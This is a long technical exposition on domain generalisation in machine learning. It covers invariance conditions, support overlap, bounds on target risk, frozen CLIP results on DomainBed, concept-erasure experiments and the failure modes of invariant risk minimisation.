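- The same set of optimal predictions occurs in every domain. For 0-1 loss, this means that each label is the best guess for at least one input in each domain. Cross-entropy is much more demanding. If some photographs in one clinic indicate a 30% probability of disease, then some photographs in every other clinic must indicate exactly 30% too.

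Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 states that φ has the lowest possible score if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The best single head on φ has the lowest average risk over all domains that any representation allows.
2. The support of φ(X) is the same in every domain.

The second condition is weaker than marginal invariance because the values can have different frequencies across domains. If X1 is +1 in 50% of one clinic's photographs and 80% of another's, shape violates marginal invariance but has the same support in both clinics.

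### The proof in both directions

In every domain, f* is the best predictor from the full input, so no head on φ can have a lower risk than f* in a target domain. The score therefore cannot fall below the average risk of f*. The representation φ(X) = f*(X) reaches this minimum because it keeps everything the head needs and, by the second assumption, has the same support in every domain.

Now let φ be any representation that meets both conditions. The best head on φ must predict as well as f*, so φ can map two inputs to the same value only if they have the same best prediction. Each value z of φ(X) therefore has one best prediction, which is the same in all domains. A head that minimises the source risk must make this prediction at every z that occurs in the source. The same values occur in the target, so the head also makes the best prediction there.

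Conversely, suppose that φ reaches the minimum score. The best head on φ must then predict as well as f*, which is the first condition. If the supports differed, some domain t would contain a value z that never occurs in some domain s. A head trained in s could give a wrong output at z without raising its risk in s, and its risk in t would then exceed the optimum. Since this pair of domains has positive probability, the score would be above the minimum, contradicting the assumption.

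### Why the result matches the full-input optimum

The minimum score is the average risk of f*. A head trained on such a φ in one domain therefore does as well in any other domain as a predictor trained on that domain's raw inputs with unlimited data. But in the two-bit example, no fixed predictor can do as well as predictors trained this way in both the training and test domains.

The two results are compatible because the colour bit violates the theorem's first assumption. The best rule changes with β, so no single f* exists. The theorem concerns domains that contain different inputs, but in the colour example the best prediction for the same input changes between domains.

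Whether the first assumption holds also depends on the loss. For 0-1 loss, it holds if β always lies strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, because the best guess then follows the shape in every domain. Shape alone then satisfies the theorem's conditions, but so does a representation that keeps both bits, because all four pairs of bits occur in every domain and any head that minimises the source error ignores the colour. For cross-entropy, the assumption fails whenever β differs between two domains.

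### Partial coverage and lost information

With unlimited data, a value that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as covered. In a sample of 1,000 cases, however, it has a 37% chance of never appearing. Johansson and colleagues allow for this by treating a value as covered only if its density in the source is at least a threshold ε. They assume that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both domains and that the loss never exceeds M. Their bound is

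target risk ≤ reweighted source risk + M·D + η

- The reweighted source risk gives each case a weight equal to the target density of φ(X) divided by its source density. Where the source density is below ε, the weight is 1.
- D measures missing support. It adds up the amount by which the target density exceeds the source density, over all values where the source density is below ε.
- η measures lost information. It is the part of the head's target risk that arises because the distribution of Y given φ(X) differs from the one in the source.

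For φ(X) = (X1, S), D equals 1 and the bound is useless, since the risk can never exceed M. For shape alone, D and η are both zero, and the bound gives the correct error of 25%. The third term, η, matters in the example with points in four quadrants, where the horizontal coordinate classifies every source point correctly and every target point incorrectly. The first two terms are then zero, but η equals 1. A developer can estimate the first two terms from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but η depends on the missing target labels.

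This creates a trade-off for the first stage. If φ is invertible, η is zero, but the domains overlap no more under φ than they do in the raw inputs. Removing information can create overlap, as dropping the stamp does, but it can also merge inputs with different labels. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that the loss tends to grow as φ becomes less invertible, which would justify training φ so that the input can be approximately reconstructed from its output.

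Their bound requires the source to cover the target, but not the reverse. Ruan and colleagues need equal supports because each of their domains can be either source or target. The two-stage method pools its training domains, so it is enough that they jointly cover each new domain. Clinics A and B together cover both stamps, and a head trained on both clinics would work in either one.

Methods that match whole distributions can miss this distinction. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem where the source fully covers the target with one where much of the target lies outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of distance between distributions, is larger for the first problem. With ε = 0.2, D ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

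They also tested matching on handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits, and they removed digits from the target one at a time, so the source always covered the target. The domain-adversarial network DANN did steadily worse as they removed more digits. They then froze its representation and fitted a new head to target labels. This head did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the representation still contained the information needed to classify the target digits. In the terms used here, DANN's own head had a high excess risk.

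More data from the same domains cannot fill a gap in their support. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for infinitely many possible inputs. If the training distribution gives every input positive probability, enough samples will eventually distinguish the correct labelling rule from any finite set of alternatives. If the distribution omits some inputs, learning can fail even when it covers infinitely many others, because two rules may differ only on the omitted inputs.

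### No representation is safe without knowledge of the target

Both conditions of Theorem 1 refer to the target domains, so a developer has to know something about those domains to satisfy the conditions. Ruan and colleagues prove that without such knowledge or further assumptions, a learned representation isn't guaranteed to outperform a constant one.

The formal result uses 0-1 loss. Suppose a developer chooses φ from the source alone, and φ beats a constant representation in some target domain whose inputs are all missing from the source. The head on φ must then label at least one of these inputs, x, differently from the constant guess. The proof constructs a bad domain in which x has probability 1 − δ and its true label is the constant guess. The remaining probability δ follows the source distribution. This domain is valid because the source does not restrict the label of x.

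If φ is a deterministic function and δ = 0.1, the head on φ is wrong in at least 90% of cases, while the constant guess is wrong in at most 10%. Other small values of δ give infinitely many more bad domains. If φ also maps x to a value outside the source's support, the worst head's error can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

The result does not show that bad domains are common. A developer who knows that only the lighting and camera can change may be able to rule them out. The result does explain why no method performs best everywhere. Ruan and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why methods for domain generalisation have struggled to outperform ERM. However, ERM has no more information about the target than those methods do, so the result does not explain why ERM in particular is so hard to beat.

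An experiment on PACS, the dataset of images in four styles, tested the importance of target knowledge. To stay close to the theory, the dataset was treated as the whole population, and a bad head was sought deliberately by adding target images with random wrong labels to the source data, each with a weight of only 10⁻⁵. The resulting head still fitted the source almost perfectly but tended to choose wrongly where the source data did not determine its predictions.

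When the encoder trained on all four styles, the average log-likelihood in the target was −0.8. When it trained without the target style, the average fell to −4.2. These correspond to typical probabilities of 45% and 1.5% for the correct class. The second result is worse than a uniform guess among the seven classes, which would give −1.9.

The difference was smaller in a more ordinary test, which used separate validation data and a standard classifier as the head. Target accuracy was 96.7% when the encoder had seen all styles and 82.6% when it had not. In both tests, the better encoder had also seen the target's labels, so the experiments measure the value of labelled target data rather than the effect of matching supports alone.

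### Few training domains

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, ask what a developer can achieve with few training domains and unlimited data from each. In their model, an input depends on stable factors, which cause the label, and on unstable factors, which are only correlated with it. Once the stable factors are known, neither the domain nor the rest of the input adds information about the label. This assumption excludes the two-bit example, where colour is still informative once the shape is known.

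They assume that the training domains together cover all values of the stable factors, and under this assumption they prove a result that applies directly to the two-stage method. If φ(X) depends only on the stable factors and keeps all their information about the label, any head with the lowest pooled training risk is optimal in every domain. The proof is essentially the one for sufficiency, but the gap in that proof does not arise here because every value of the stable factors occurs in training.

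Without an invariant representation, a predictor that is optimal in all training domains still generalises if these domains cover every combination of stable and unstable factors. With ten kinds of object and fifty backgrounds, that means covering 500 combinations, whereas with an invariant φ the domains need to cover only the ten kinds of object. But φ must be found first. If each kind of object in the training data appears only against its own background, the data don't determine whether φ should keep the object or the background.

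Vuong and colleagues also give a third sufficient condition, that the predictor stays optimal on all altered versions of the training data that preserve the stable factors. A developer with few domains cannot verify any of the three, so Vuong and colleagues emphasise two necessary conditions. The predictor must be optimal in every training domain, and φ must retain all the information in X about the stable factors, as far as these factors matter for the label. Some head on a frozen φ can be optimal in every domain if and only if φ meets the second condition. This condition allows φ to retain unstable information too, but ordinary training may then fail to find that head.

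They use this to explain why many methods fail to improve on ERM. In pursuing invariance, the methods discard stable information. One example is the information bottleneck, a penalty that makes φ keep as little information about X as the training task allows. With few domains, an easy feature such as texture may be enough for the training task, and the penalty then removes shape. On PACS, raising the penalty strength from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8% and accuracy on unseen sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

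Ruan and colleagues found that a similar compression penalty improved the worst-case results on PACS, but they gave their encoder labelled data from all four styles. Discarding everything the task doesn't need is safer when the training data cover every domain where the task will arise.

Vuong and colleagues propose aligning representations only among cases with similar predicted labels, so that differences in label frequencies do not force φ to drop useful information. Their method averaged 64.6% accuracy over five image datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 62.6% for DANN. On VLCS, a group of four photograph collections, it reached 76.4%, below IRM's 78.5%. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training, reached 66.9% across the five datasets without any alignment. Vuong and colleagues suggest that weight averaging preserves more of the stable information, but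 their argument is informal and the accuracy figures do not test it directly.

### Augmentations that carry no domain information

A developer rarely has labelled data from every domain, but Ruan and colleagues show that unlabelled data can be enough if the developer has suitable augmentations. An augmentation A is a randomly altered version or description of the input. The encoder learns to retain as much information about A as possible, while keeping the same support in every domain. The result is an optimal representation if the augmentation has two properties:

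- It preserves the task. If two inputs have the same distribution of augmentations, they must also have the same best prediction.
- It is domain-agnostic. Every distribution of augmentations that occurs for some input in one domain must also occur for some input in each of the others.

Rotating an image or changing its colours usually preserves the information the task needs, but a rotated sketch is still a sketch. Its augmentations never coincide with those of a photograph, so training on them does not push the encoder to give the two the same representation. Text descriptions are closer to domain-agnostic, because a sketch and a photograph can both have the caption "a dog", although some captions mention that the image is a sketch. In the stamp example, replacing S with a coin flip makes the augmentation domain-agnostic, because A then depends only on the shape, and both shapes occur in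 both clinics.

In the ordinary PACS test, pairing each image with others of the same class from any style gave a target accuracy of 96.7%. Pairing across styles only 10% of the time gave 96.6%. Standard image augmentations gave 61.7%, although accuracy in the source domains was still 90.1%. Pairing only within a style gave 96.2% on PACS, so crossing domains seemed to matter little there. It mattered more on VLCS, where pairing across any domain gave 84.7% and pairing within one domain gave 77.5%. All these methods except the standard augmentations used labels, which a developer without labelled target data would not have.

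### Frozen CLIP as an approximation

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, comes close to this recipe but lacks a penalty that enforces matching supports. Ruan and colleagues froze CLIP and fitted linear classifiers on DomainBed, a benchmark that holds out one domain at a time. They also added a small trainable network on top of the frozen model, with a penalty for representations that reveal the domain. For the last column of the table, they trained this network on the target domain as well, to estimate what an ideal representation could achieve. All figures are percent accuracy in the target domain.

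| Dataset | ERM | Best earlier method | Frozen CLIP | CLIP with added network | Added network trained on target too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.6 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| PACS | 86.7 | 87.2 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 97.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.4 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 | 54.4 | 36.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.3 | 41.8 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 66.7 |

These were record results on four of the five datasets in 2022. A smaller CLIP with an architecture similar to that of the earlier methods also beat them on the same four, so model size was not the only reason. The exception is Terra Incognita, the wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Ruan and colleagues think CLIP's training data probably did not cover such images.

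The benefit of the added network is less certain. The researchers chose its settings by accuracy in the target domain, arguing that their theory requires some information about that domain. When they used accuracy in the training domains instead, the network no longer helped on PACS (93.5% with or without it) and added only 0.3 points on OfficeHome. Frozen CLIP itself kept its lead over ERM on the same four datasets.

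Ruan and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its text descriptions. As evidence, they showed that DINO, a model trained with standard image augmentations, reached only 76.1% on PACS even with the added network. But DINO was also trained on different data than CLIP, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the text.

Later work suggests that CLIP's robustness comes from its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined training set size, language supervision and the loss function separately, and concluded that none of them explained CLIP's large gains in robustness. Changing the source of the training images had a substantial effect. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes an experiment in which models trained with SimCLR, a method that uses standard augmentations and no text, were as robust as CLIP relative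 to their ordinary accuracy. Domain-agnostic augmentations are sufficient in the theory, but diverse training data can apparently have much of the same effect.

A high score on DomainBed may partly reflect what the model saw in pretraining. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) questions whether the usual tests of CLIP are hard enough, citing evidence that its pretraining data included the test domains. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) split the benchmark's images by whether a pretrained model had already learned to match them with their class names. On OfficeHome, fine-tuned models scored 87% to 91% on the images already matched and 57% to 60% on the rest. The gap was about as large for DINOv2, which learns without text, as for CLIP.

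Part of this gap follows from how the paper grouped the images, since those that a pretrained model matches well are likely to be easier. When the paper instead divided the images by visual similarity to the pretraining data, the gap on OfficeHome shrank to 86.8% against 78.3%. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) also cites an experiment in which CLIP stayed robust after researchers removed pretraining images that resembled the test data. Close matches therefore do not fully explain CLIP's robustness, but removing them may leave sketches or paintings from which a model could learn a style.

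## How much a small departure from invariance can cost

The guarantees so far require exact invariance, which a trained representation rarely achieves. Depending on the sense in which the departure from invariance is small, the head may still be almost optimal in a new domain, or it may be wrong 90% of the time.

### A bound in total variation

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and L and the head can be any function. Let w be the best head on φ in domain e, and w′ the best head on φ in a new domain e′. At a value z of φ(X), the total variation distance between the two domains' label distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

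TV(z) = ½ Σ_y |Pₑ(y | z) − Pₑ′(y | z)|

It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no label in common. The excess risk of w in the new domain satisfies

Rₑ′(w∘φ) − Rₑ′(w′∘φ) ≤ 2L · 𝔼[TV(φ(X)) | E = e′]

The proof takes one value z at a time. Let d(y) = ℓ(w(z), y) − ℓ(w′(z), y) be the extra loss from using w instead of w′ when the label is y. The excess risk at z is the average of d(y) under Pₑ′(y | z). Under Pₑ(y | z), the average of d(y) is at most zero, because w(z) is the best output in e. The excess risk is therefore at most the difference between the two averages:

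Σ_y [Pₑ′(y | z) − Pₑ(y | z)] · d(y)

Changing one distribution into the other moves a share TV(z) of the probability between labels. Since d(y) lies between −L and L, its average changes by at most 2L·TV(z). Averaging over the values of φ(X) in e′ gives the bound.

Under sufficiency, TV(z) is zero everywhere, and so is the excess risk. The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Suppose there are two labels and the loss is 0-1. If one label has probability just above 1/2 in e and never occurs in e′, the distance is about 1/2, but in e′ the old head is always wrong and the new one is always right, so the excess risk is 1.

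The bound is often loose because it doesn't account for how much more probability the head gives one label than the other. Suppose φ keeps both bits of the two-bit example and the head is trained on the pooled data (β = 0.15). In a new domain with β = 0.2, the average distance is 0.043, so the bound allows an excess error of 8.5 percentage points. The actual excess is zero because following the colour is still the best rule. At β = 0.9, the average distance is 0.64 and the bound exceeds 100 points, while the actual excess is 80.

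The bound applies only if every value of φ(X) in the new domain also occurs in e, because training does not determine the head's output on other values. It also weights the values by their frequency in the new domain, which the developer does not observe. Suppose φ outputs the shape for ordinary photographs and the colour for flash photographs, along with which kind of photograph it is. Colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the new clinic. If 1% of the training photographs use a flash, weighting by the training frequencies gives an average distance of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which suggests an excess error of at most 1.6 percentage points. If half of the new clinic's photographs use a flash, the correct average is 0.4 and the actual excess error is 40 percentage points.

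### Leaks that are small only in size

The representation φ(X) = X1 + 0.01·X2 never differs from the shape bit by more than 0.01. It takes the values −1.01, −0.99, 0.99 and 1.01, so its value determines both bits. An unrestricted head trained on the pooled data predicts −1, +1, −1 and +1 for these values, respectively. This is the rule ERM learns from the raw inputs, and it is wrong 90% of the time at β = 0.9.

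Measures that depend on the scale of φ's output don't detect the problem. One example is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For either label, the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of φ(X) at β = 0.15 and β = 0.9 is only 0.015, although their total variation distance is 0.75. Dividing φ by 100 would shrink the Wasserstein distance a hundredfold without removing any information.

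The class of heads also matters. A linear head on this single number cannot alternate between labels four times. It predicts from the sign of φ(X), which is the shape, and is wrong 25% of the time in every domain.

Linear heads lose this protection if the colour has its own coordinate, as in φ(X) = (X1, 0.01·X2). In the pooled data, the correlation is 0.5 between shape and label, 0.7 between colour and label, and 0.35 between shape and colour, so least squares fits the prediction 0.29·X1 + 0.60·X2. The coefficient on the small coordinate is 60, which offsets the factor of 0.01. Because colour has the larger weight, the prediction has the same sign as the colour, and the head again errs 90% of the time at β = 0.9.

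A ridge penalty discourages large coefficients. If the developer adds 0.01 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error, an effective colour weight c adds 0.01·(100c)² = 100c² to the loss. The fitted weights become 0.49 on shape and 0.005 on colour, which restores an accuracy of 75%. Even a penalty of 0.00006 would make the shape weight larger than the colour weight. But this protection depends on the scale of the features. If the developer first rescales every coordinate to unit variance, as is common, the same penalty of 0.01 gives weights of 0.29 on shape and 0.59 on colour, and the head's predictions follow colour again.

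### Leaks that carry little information

A leak that carries little information is different, because no head can amplify it. Suppose φ(X) = (X1, C), where C is a noisy copy of the colour that is right with probability 1/2 + δ. In the pooled training data, C agrees with the label with probability

(0.5 + δ) × 0.85 + (0.5 − δ) × 0.15 = 0.5 + 0.7δ

Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so the best classification follows the shape until 0.7δ exceeds 0.25, at δ ≈ 0.36. Below this threshold, the leak changes the predicted probabilities but no decisions. At δ = 0.1, the trained head's square loss at β = 0.9 is 0.026 higher than that of the best head on the same φ.

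Above the threshold, the head switches to the copy and its error at β = 0.9 jumps from 25% to about 79%. The threshold rises with the strength of the stable feature.

| Representation | Head | Error in pooled training data | Error at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + 0.01·X2 | unrestricted | 15% | 90% |
| X1 + 0.01·X2 | linear | 25% | 25% |
| (X1, 0.01·X2) | least squares | 15% | 90% |
| (X1, 0.01·X2) | ridge, penalty 0.01 | 25% | 25% |
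| (X1, C) with δ = 0.1 | unrestricted | 25% | 25% |
| (X1, C) with δ = 0.4 | unrestricted | 22% | 82% |

### New classifiers recover attributes that training seemed to remove

Real representations often contain the kind of leak that a new head can use. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a recurrent network on tweets to predict either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. As in DANN, the network also learned to defeat an adversary, which here predicted the tweet author's race, gender or age from the network's output. The race labels were estimated from location and wording, so they largely reflect dialect. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier to predict the same attribute, which is the second stage of the two-stage method with a different label.

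In the sentiment task, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a new classifier with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%. On tweets the network had not seen in training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. In the mention task, such a classifier predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without adversarial training. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries sometimes reduced the leak but never eliminated it.

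The leak was larger when race and sentiment were correlated in training, as colour and label are in the two-bit example. In that case, a new classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy after standard adversarial training, and up to 69.4% with larger adversaries.

A copy of the colour that is right 56% of the time changes no decisions in the two-bit example, but an average accuracy of 56% can include cases where the attribute is much easier to recover. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and found 946 tweets on which at least nine of the ten new classifiers agreed. Their shared prediction was correct for 82% of these tweets. If such tweets became more common in a new domain, the leak would matter more there, for the same reason as with the flash photographs.

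Later work on concept erasure removes a known attribute from a frozen representation. LEACE, a widely used method, gives groups with different values of the attribute the same mean while changing the representation as little as possible. No linear predictor of the attribute can then beat a constant on the data used to fit LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, tested LEACE on face images with four frozen encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, one to predict and one to erase. A linear classifier of the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance) on the fitting data and 0.54 to 0.55 on new data. A small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90 on new data, so a nonlinear head could still recover most of the erased information.

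He and colleagues also studied chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung after erasing information about whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.87. The AUROC of the linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. This classifier's average score must be the same with and without a tube, so it has to treat the tube as evidence against the disease, much as a marginal penalty gives colour a negative weight in the two-bit example.

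He and colleagues prove that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict. If the task and the attribute are correlated, a representation cannot equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task. This is a linear counterpart of the conflict between marginal and label-conditional invariance. When they equalised the means only within each diagnosis, the linear classifier's AUROC recovered to 0.87, and the tube was no easier to detect than after LEACE.

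Nonlinear erasure also leaves some information about the attribute behind. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested several methods on text representations from the language model BERT. After erasure with the best earlier methods, new nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender or race with an accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above chance from a frozen BERT, and 12 to 14 points above chance from a fine-tuned one. Their own method, Obliviator, penalises a kernel-based measure of nonlinear dependence. It brought recovery close to chance but lost some task accuracy, and lost more when the attribute and the task were strongly correlated in the data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. When its method keeps fewer dimensions, the representation retains less detail and the attribute is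 harder to recover, with accuracy near chance in some configurations.

An attribute can remain in a representation even when attempts to recover it fail. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that nonlinear methods usually leave it unclear whether they removed the attribute or only made it harder to find. The guarantee for their own method requires the representation and the attribute to be exactly independent in the whole population, and they acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve this.

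These experiments measure how much of an attribute survives, not how a task head performs when the attribute's relation to the label changes. A head uses a surviving attribute only if doing so lowers its training loss. The erasure methods also have labels for the attribute. A developer who wants to remove every difference between clinics may only know which clinic each photograph came from. That problem is harder, so the results probably overstate what a first stage can remove.

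### What an information-theoretic bound adds

Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population. They use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and does not change if the developer rescales φ without losing information. The information that the representation and label give about the domain splits into two parts:

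I(φ(X), Y; E) = I(φ(X); E) + I(Y; E | φ(X))

The first part is zero under marginal invariance and the second is zero under sufficiency. For any fixed head and a loss between 0 and L, the probability that the risk in a new domain differs from the average over domains by at least ε is at most

(L / 2ε) · √(2·I(φ(X), Y; E))

with the information in natural units. Suppose β = 0.1 and β = 0.9 are equally likely in the two-bit example. For φ(X) = X1 + 0.01·X2, the bound is 0.43/ε. At ε = 0.4 this exceeds 1 and excludes nothing, which is correct because a head that follows the colour is always 40 points from its average error of 50%. For the noisy copy with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.08/ε, so a deviation of 40 points has a probability of at most 20%. For shape alone, the bound is zero.

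The bound concerns changes in risk, but Dong and colleagues also have a result about excess risk. Applied to φ(X), it implies that under cross-entropy, any fixed head has an average excess risk over the domains of at least I(Y; E | φ(X)). This minimum is 0.41 bits for X1 + 0.01·X2 and 0.014 bits for the noisy copy. Retraining the head on more data from the same mixture of domains cannot lower it.

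The total variation bound and a standard inequality together imply that the excess risk is at most L·√(2k), where k is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the new and old label distributions given φ(X). This guarantees an excess error of at most 5 points only if k is no larger than 0.00125, so the departure from invariance has to be very small, even by the right measure, for the bound to be useful.

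Dong and colleagues prove a further bound that uses only I(φ(X); E), the part that marginal matching reduces. It applies to losses such as the error rate and limits the probability that the risk exceeds its average by at least ε:

(L / (ε√2)) · √I(φ(X); E) + 2R*/ε

Here R* is the lowest average risk that any single head on φ can achieve over all domains. If labels are noisy, R* can make the bound useless. For shape alone, R* is 0.25 and the bound is 0.5/ε, which is uninformative for deviations of up to 50 points even though the error is 25% in every domain. R* also cannot be inferred from the training error. In Zhao and colleagues' example, where φ moves two intervals on top of each other, the source error can be zero but R* is 0.5.

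Estimating I(φ(X); E) would require data from the test domains, so Dong and colleagues use the training domains as a proxy. They argue that the proxy is accurate if the learned parameters do not depend much on any one training domain, so they match the gradients of the loss across domains as well as the representations. On Colored MNIST, their method reached 70.6% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 65.6% for IRM and 14.0% for ERM. On the seven datasets of DomainBed, it averaged 71.2%, compared with 68.7% for ERM. Excluding the benchmark's version of Colored MNIST reduces this lead from 2.5 points to about 0.6. The method trains the representation and head together, so these results do not test the effect of freezing the representation.

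### What a bound with three kinds of feature adds

*Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what can go wrong after perfect matching in the training domains. It divides a representation's features into three groups. Domain-invariant features have the same distribution in every domain, domain-variant features differ between training domains, and "spurious invariant" features are the same in all training domains but change in some target domain. Colour is meant to be a spurious invariant feature if all the cats in the training data are black and all the dogs are white.

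Their bound on the target risk adds four terms to a weighted average of the training risks:

- the distance between the target's domain-variant features and the nearest distribution in a set built from the training domains;
- the largest distance between any two training domains in these features;
- the effect of the spurious invariant features, which is the largest difference B between their target and training densities, multiplied by a measure of how strongly a head can respond to them;
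- the disagreement between the domains' labelling rules.

Matching the training domains removes the first two of these terms but not the third. Reducing the third requires more varied training data, for example through augmentation, so that spurious features no longer appear invariant. The bound therefore supports combining matching with more varied data. The developer cannot calculate the bound in advance, because three of the added terms depend on the target domain. The bound also assumes that the domain-invariant features determine the label exactly, so it does not apply to the two-bit example.

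A synthetic example in the paper illustrates the third term and a problem with it. The label is the shape of an object, either a circle or a square. Circles are blue and squares are red in both training domains, but the colours are swapped in the target. Matching removes the background texture, which differs between the training domains, but keeps shape and colour. A linear head can then fit the training data perfectly using either shape or colour. In the target, a head that uses shape is always right, while one that uses colour is always wrong.

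However, the paper defines its groups and the quantity B by the distribution of the features without the label or the shape. Half of the objects are red in every domain, so B is zero. The training risk and the other terms are also zero once texture is gone. The bound therefore puts the colour-based head's target risk at zero, but the actual risk is 100%. The bound would have to compare the distribution of colour given shape across domains to cover this failure.

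The experiments support the practical advice better than the formula. Wang and colleagues used MixStyle, which creates new domains by mixing the visual styles of existing ones. Increasing the training domains from three to six raised average target accuracy from 62.3% to 78.1% on a set of digit datasets, from 75.1% to 79.3% on PACS and from 61.9% to 62.8% on OfficeHome. Penalizing the Wasserstein distance between training domains further reduced the gap between training and target error in most cases. A separate classifier also distinguished the training domains less accurately under this penalty, so the penalty did more than shrink the features. The domains were as easy to tell apart with IRMv1 as with ERM, which is expected because IRM does not require marginal invariance.

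Matching did not always help. When photographs were the target domain in PACS, the Wasserstein penalty increased both the training error and the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty removed information about the classes.

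## Why a representation can pass the training test without being invariant

A representation can pass an invariance test in the training domains, sometimes exactly and with unlimited data, and still depend on features that change in other domains. Fitting the head afterwards rarely reveals this dependence, because it uses the same training domains. One cause is differences in label frequencies, which reweighting can correct. The others are too few or too similar training domains, limitations of the test itself, and small samples.

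### Too few training domains

The two-bit example has only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model that can have many. The label is +1 with the same probability η in every domain. Given the label, the vector z_c of stable features and the vector z_e of unstable features follow normal distributions:

z_c ~ N(Y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)

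z_e ~ N(Y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

Only μ_e and σ_e vary between domains. The input is x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. The best predictor that uses only the stable features has log-odds 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² + log(η/(1−η)) in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this predictor the optimal invariant predictor.

Let d be the number of unstable features and m the number of training domains. If f and φ are linear and data are unlimited, IRM succeeds or fails according to a threshold:

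- If m > d, then apart from degenerate cases, every representation that satisfies IRM with a non-zero head ignores the unstable features.
- If m ≤ d and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies IRM, uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. IRM looks for the lowest risk, so its solution uses unstable features too.

A representation φ can pass the training test while using unstable features if there are too few training domains. Suppose φ includes a weighted sum p·z_e of the unstable features. The best coefficient on this sum is twice its mean (for label +1) divided by its variance, which is the same in every training domain when p·μ_e/σ_e² is. Each domain therefore adds one equation that p must satisfy. Since p has d entries, one for each unstable feature, a solution exists as long as there are no more domains than unstable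 features.

For example, suppose the data has one stable feature with mean ±1 and two unstable features, all with variance 1. For label +1, the unstable features have means (2, 1) in one training domain and (1, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 3 and variance 2 in both domains, so its best coefficient is always 3 in training and it passes IRM's test. In the test domain, the unstable features' means for label +1 are (−2, −1).

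| Features used | Error in both training domains | Error in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of unstable features | 1.7% | 98% |
| Both | 1% | 93% |

A third training domain with means (2, −1) would show that the sum is not invariant, because the sum would have mean 1 there and require a coefficient of 1. No other combination of the unstable features would pass the test in all three domains.

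The second row of the table illustrates another theorem. Below the threshold, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy IRM and still make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. It makes fewer errors in each training domain where the unstable combination has the stronger signal relative to its noise, unless the labels are very unbalanced. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more unstable dimensions than there are training domains. An earlier guarantee for linear IRM, by Arjovsky and colleagues, required even more domains and did not cover what happens with fewer.

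### Recovering the stable subspace directly

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) takes a different approach to the same model, using the two-stage method with a linear φ. It first finds the linear combinations of the inputs whose distribution given the label stays the same across domains, then fits an ordinary predictor on them.

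One version of the method compares the mean of x across domains among cases with label +1. The stable features contribute the same amount to this mean in every domain, so the means of two domains differ only in unstable directions. With d + 1 domains, the differences can span all d unstable directions, and the linear combinations of x orthogonal to them are stable. The method therefore needs as many domains as linear IRM, but it uses standard linear algebra instead of IRM's difficult optimisation.

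The other version uses covariances and can need far fewer domains. If σ_e differs between two domains, the difference between their covariance matrices given the label is non-zero in every unstable direction and zero in every stable one. Two domains can then be enough, however large d is. In the example with two unstable features, though, all variances equal 1 in every domain, so the covariances don't distinguish unstable directions from stable ones.

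Both versions look for label-conditional invariance, so they suit anti-causal tasks but can discard stable features if the features cause the label.

### Different behaviour away from the training data

A non-linear representation can pass the training test without being invariant even when there are more training domains than unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a representation, φ, that almost exactly satisfies the penalised form of IRM. The resulting predictor matches the optimal invariant one on nearly all training cases, but in domains far from the training ones it behaves like one trained with ERM.

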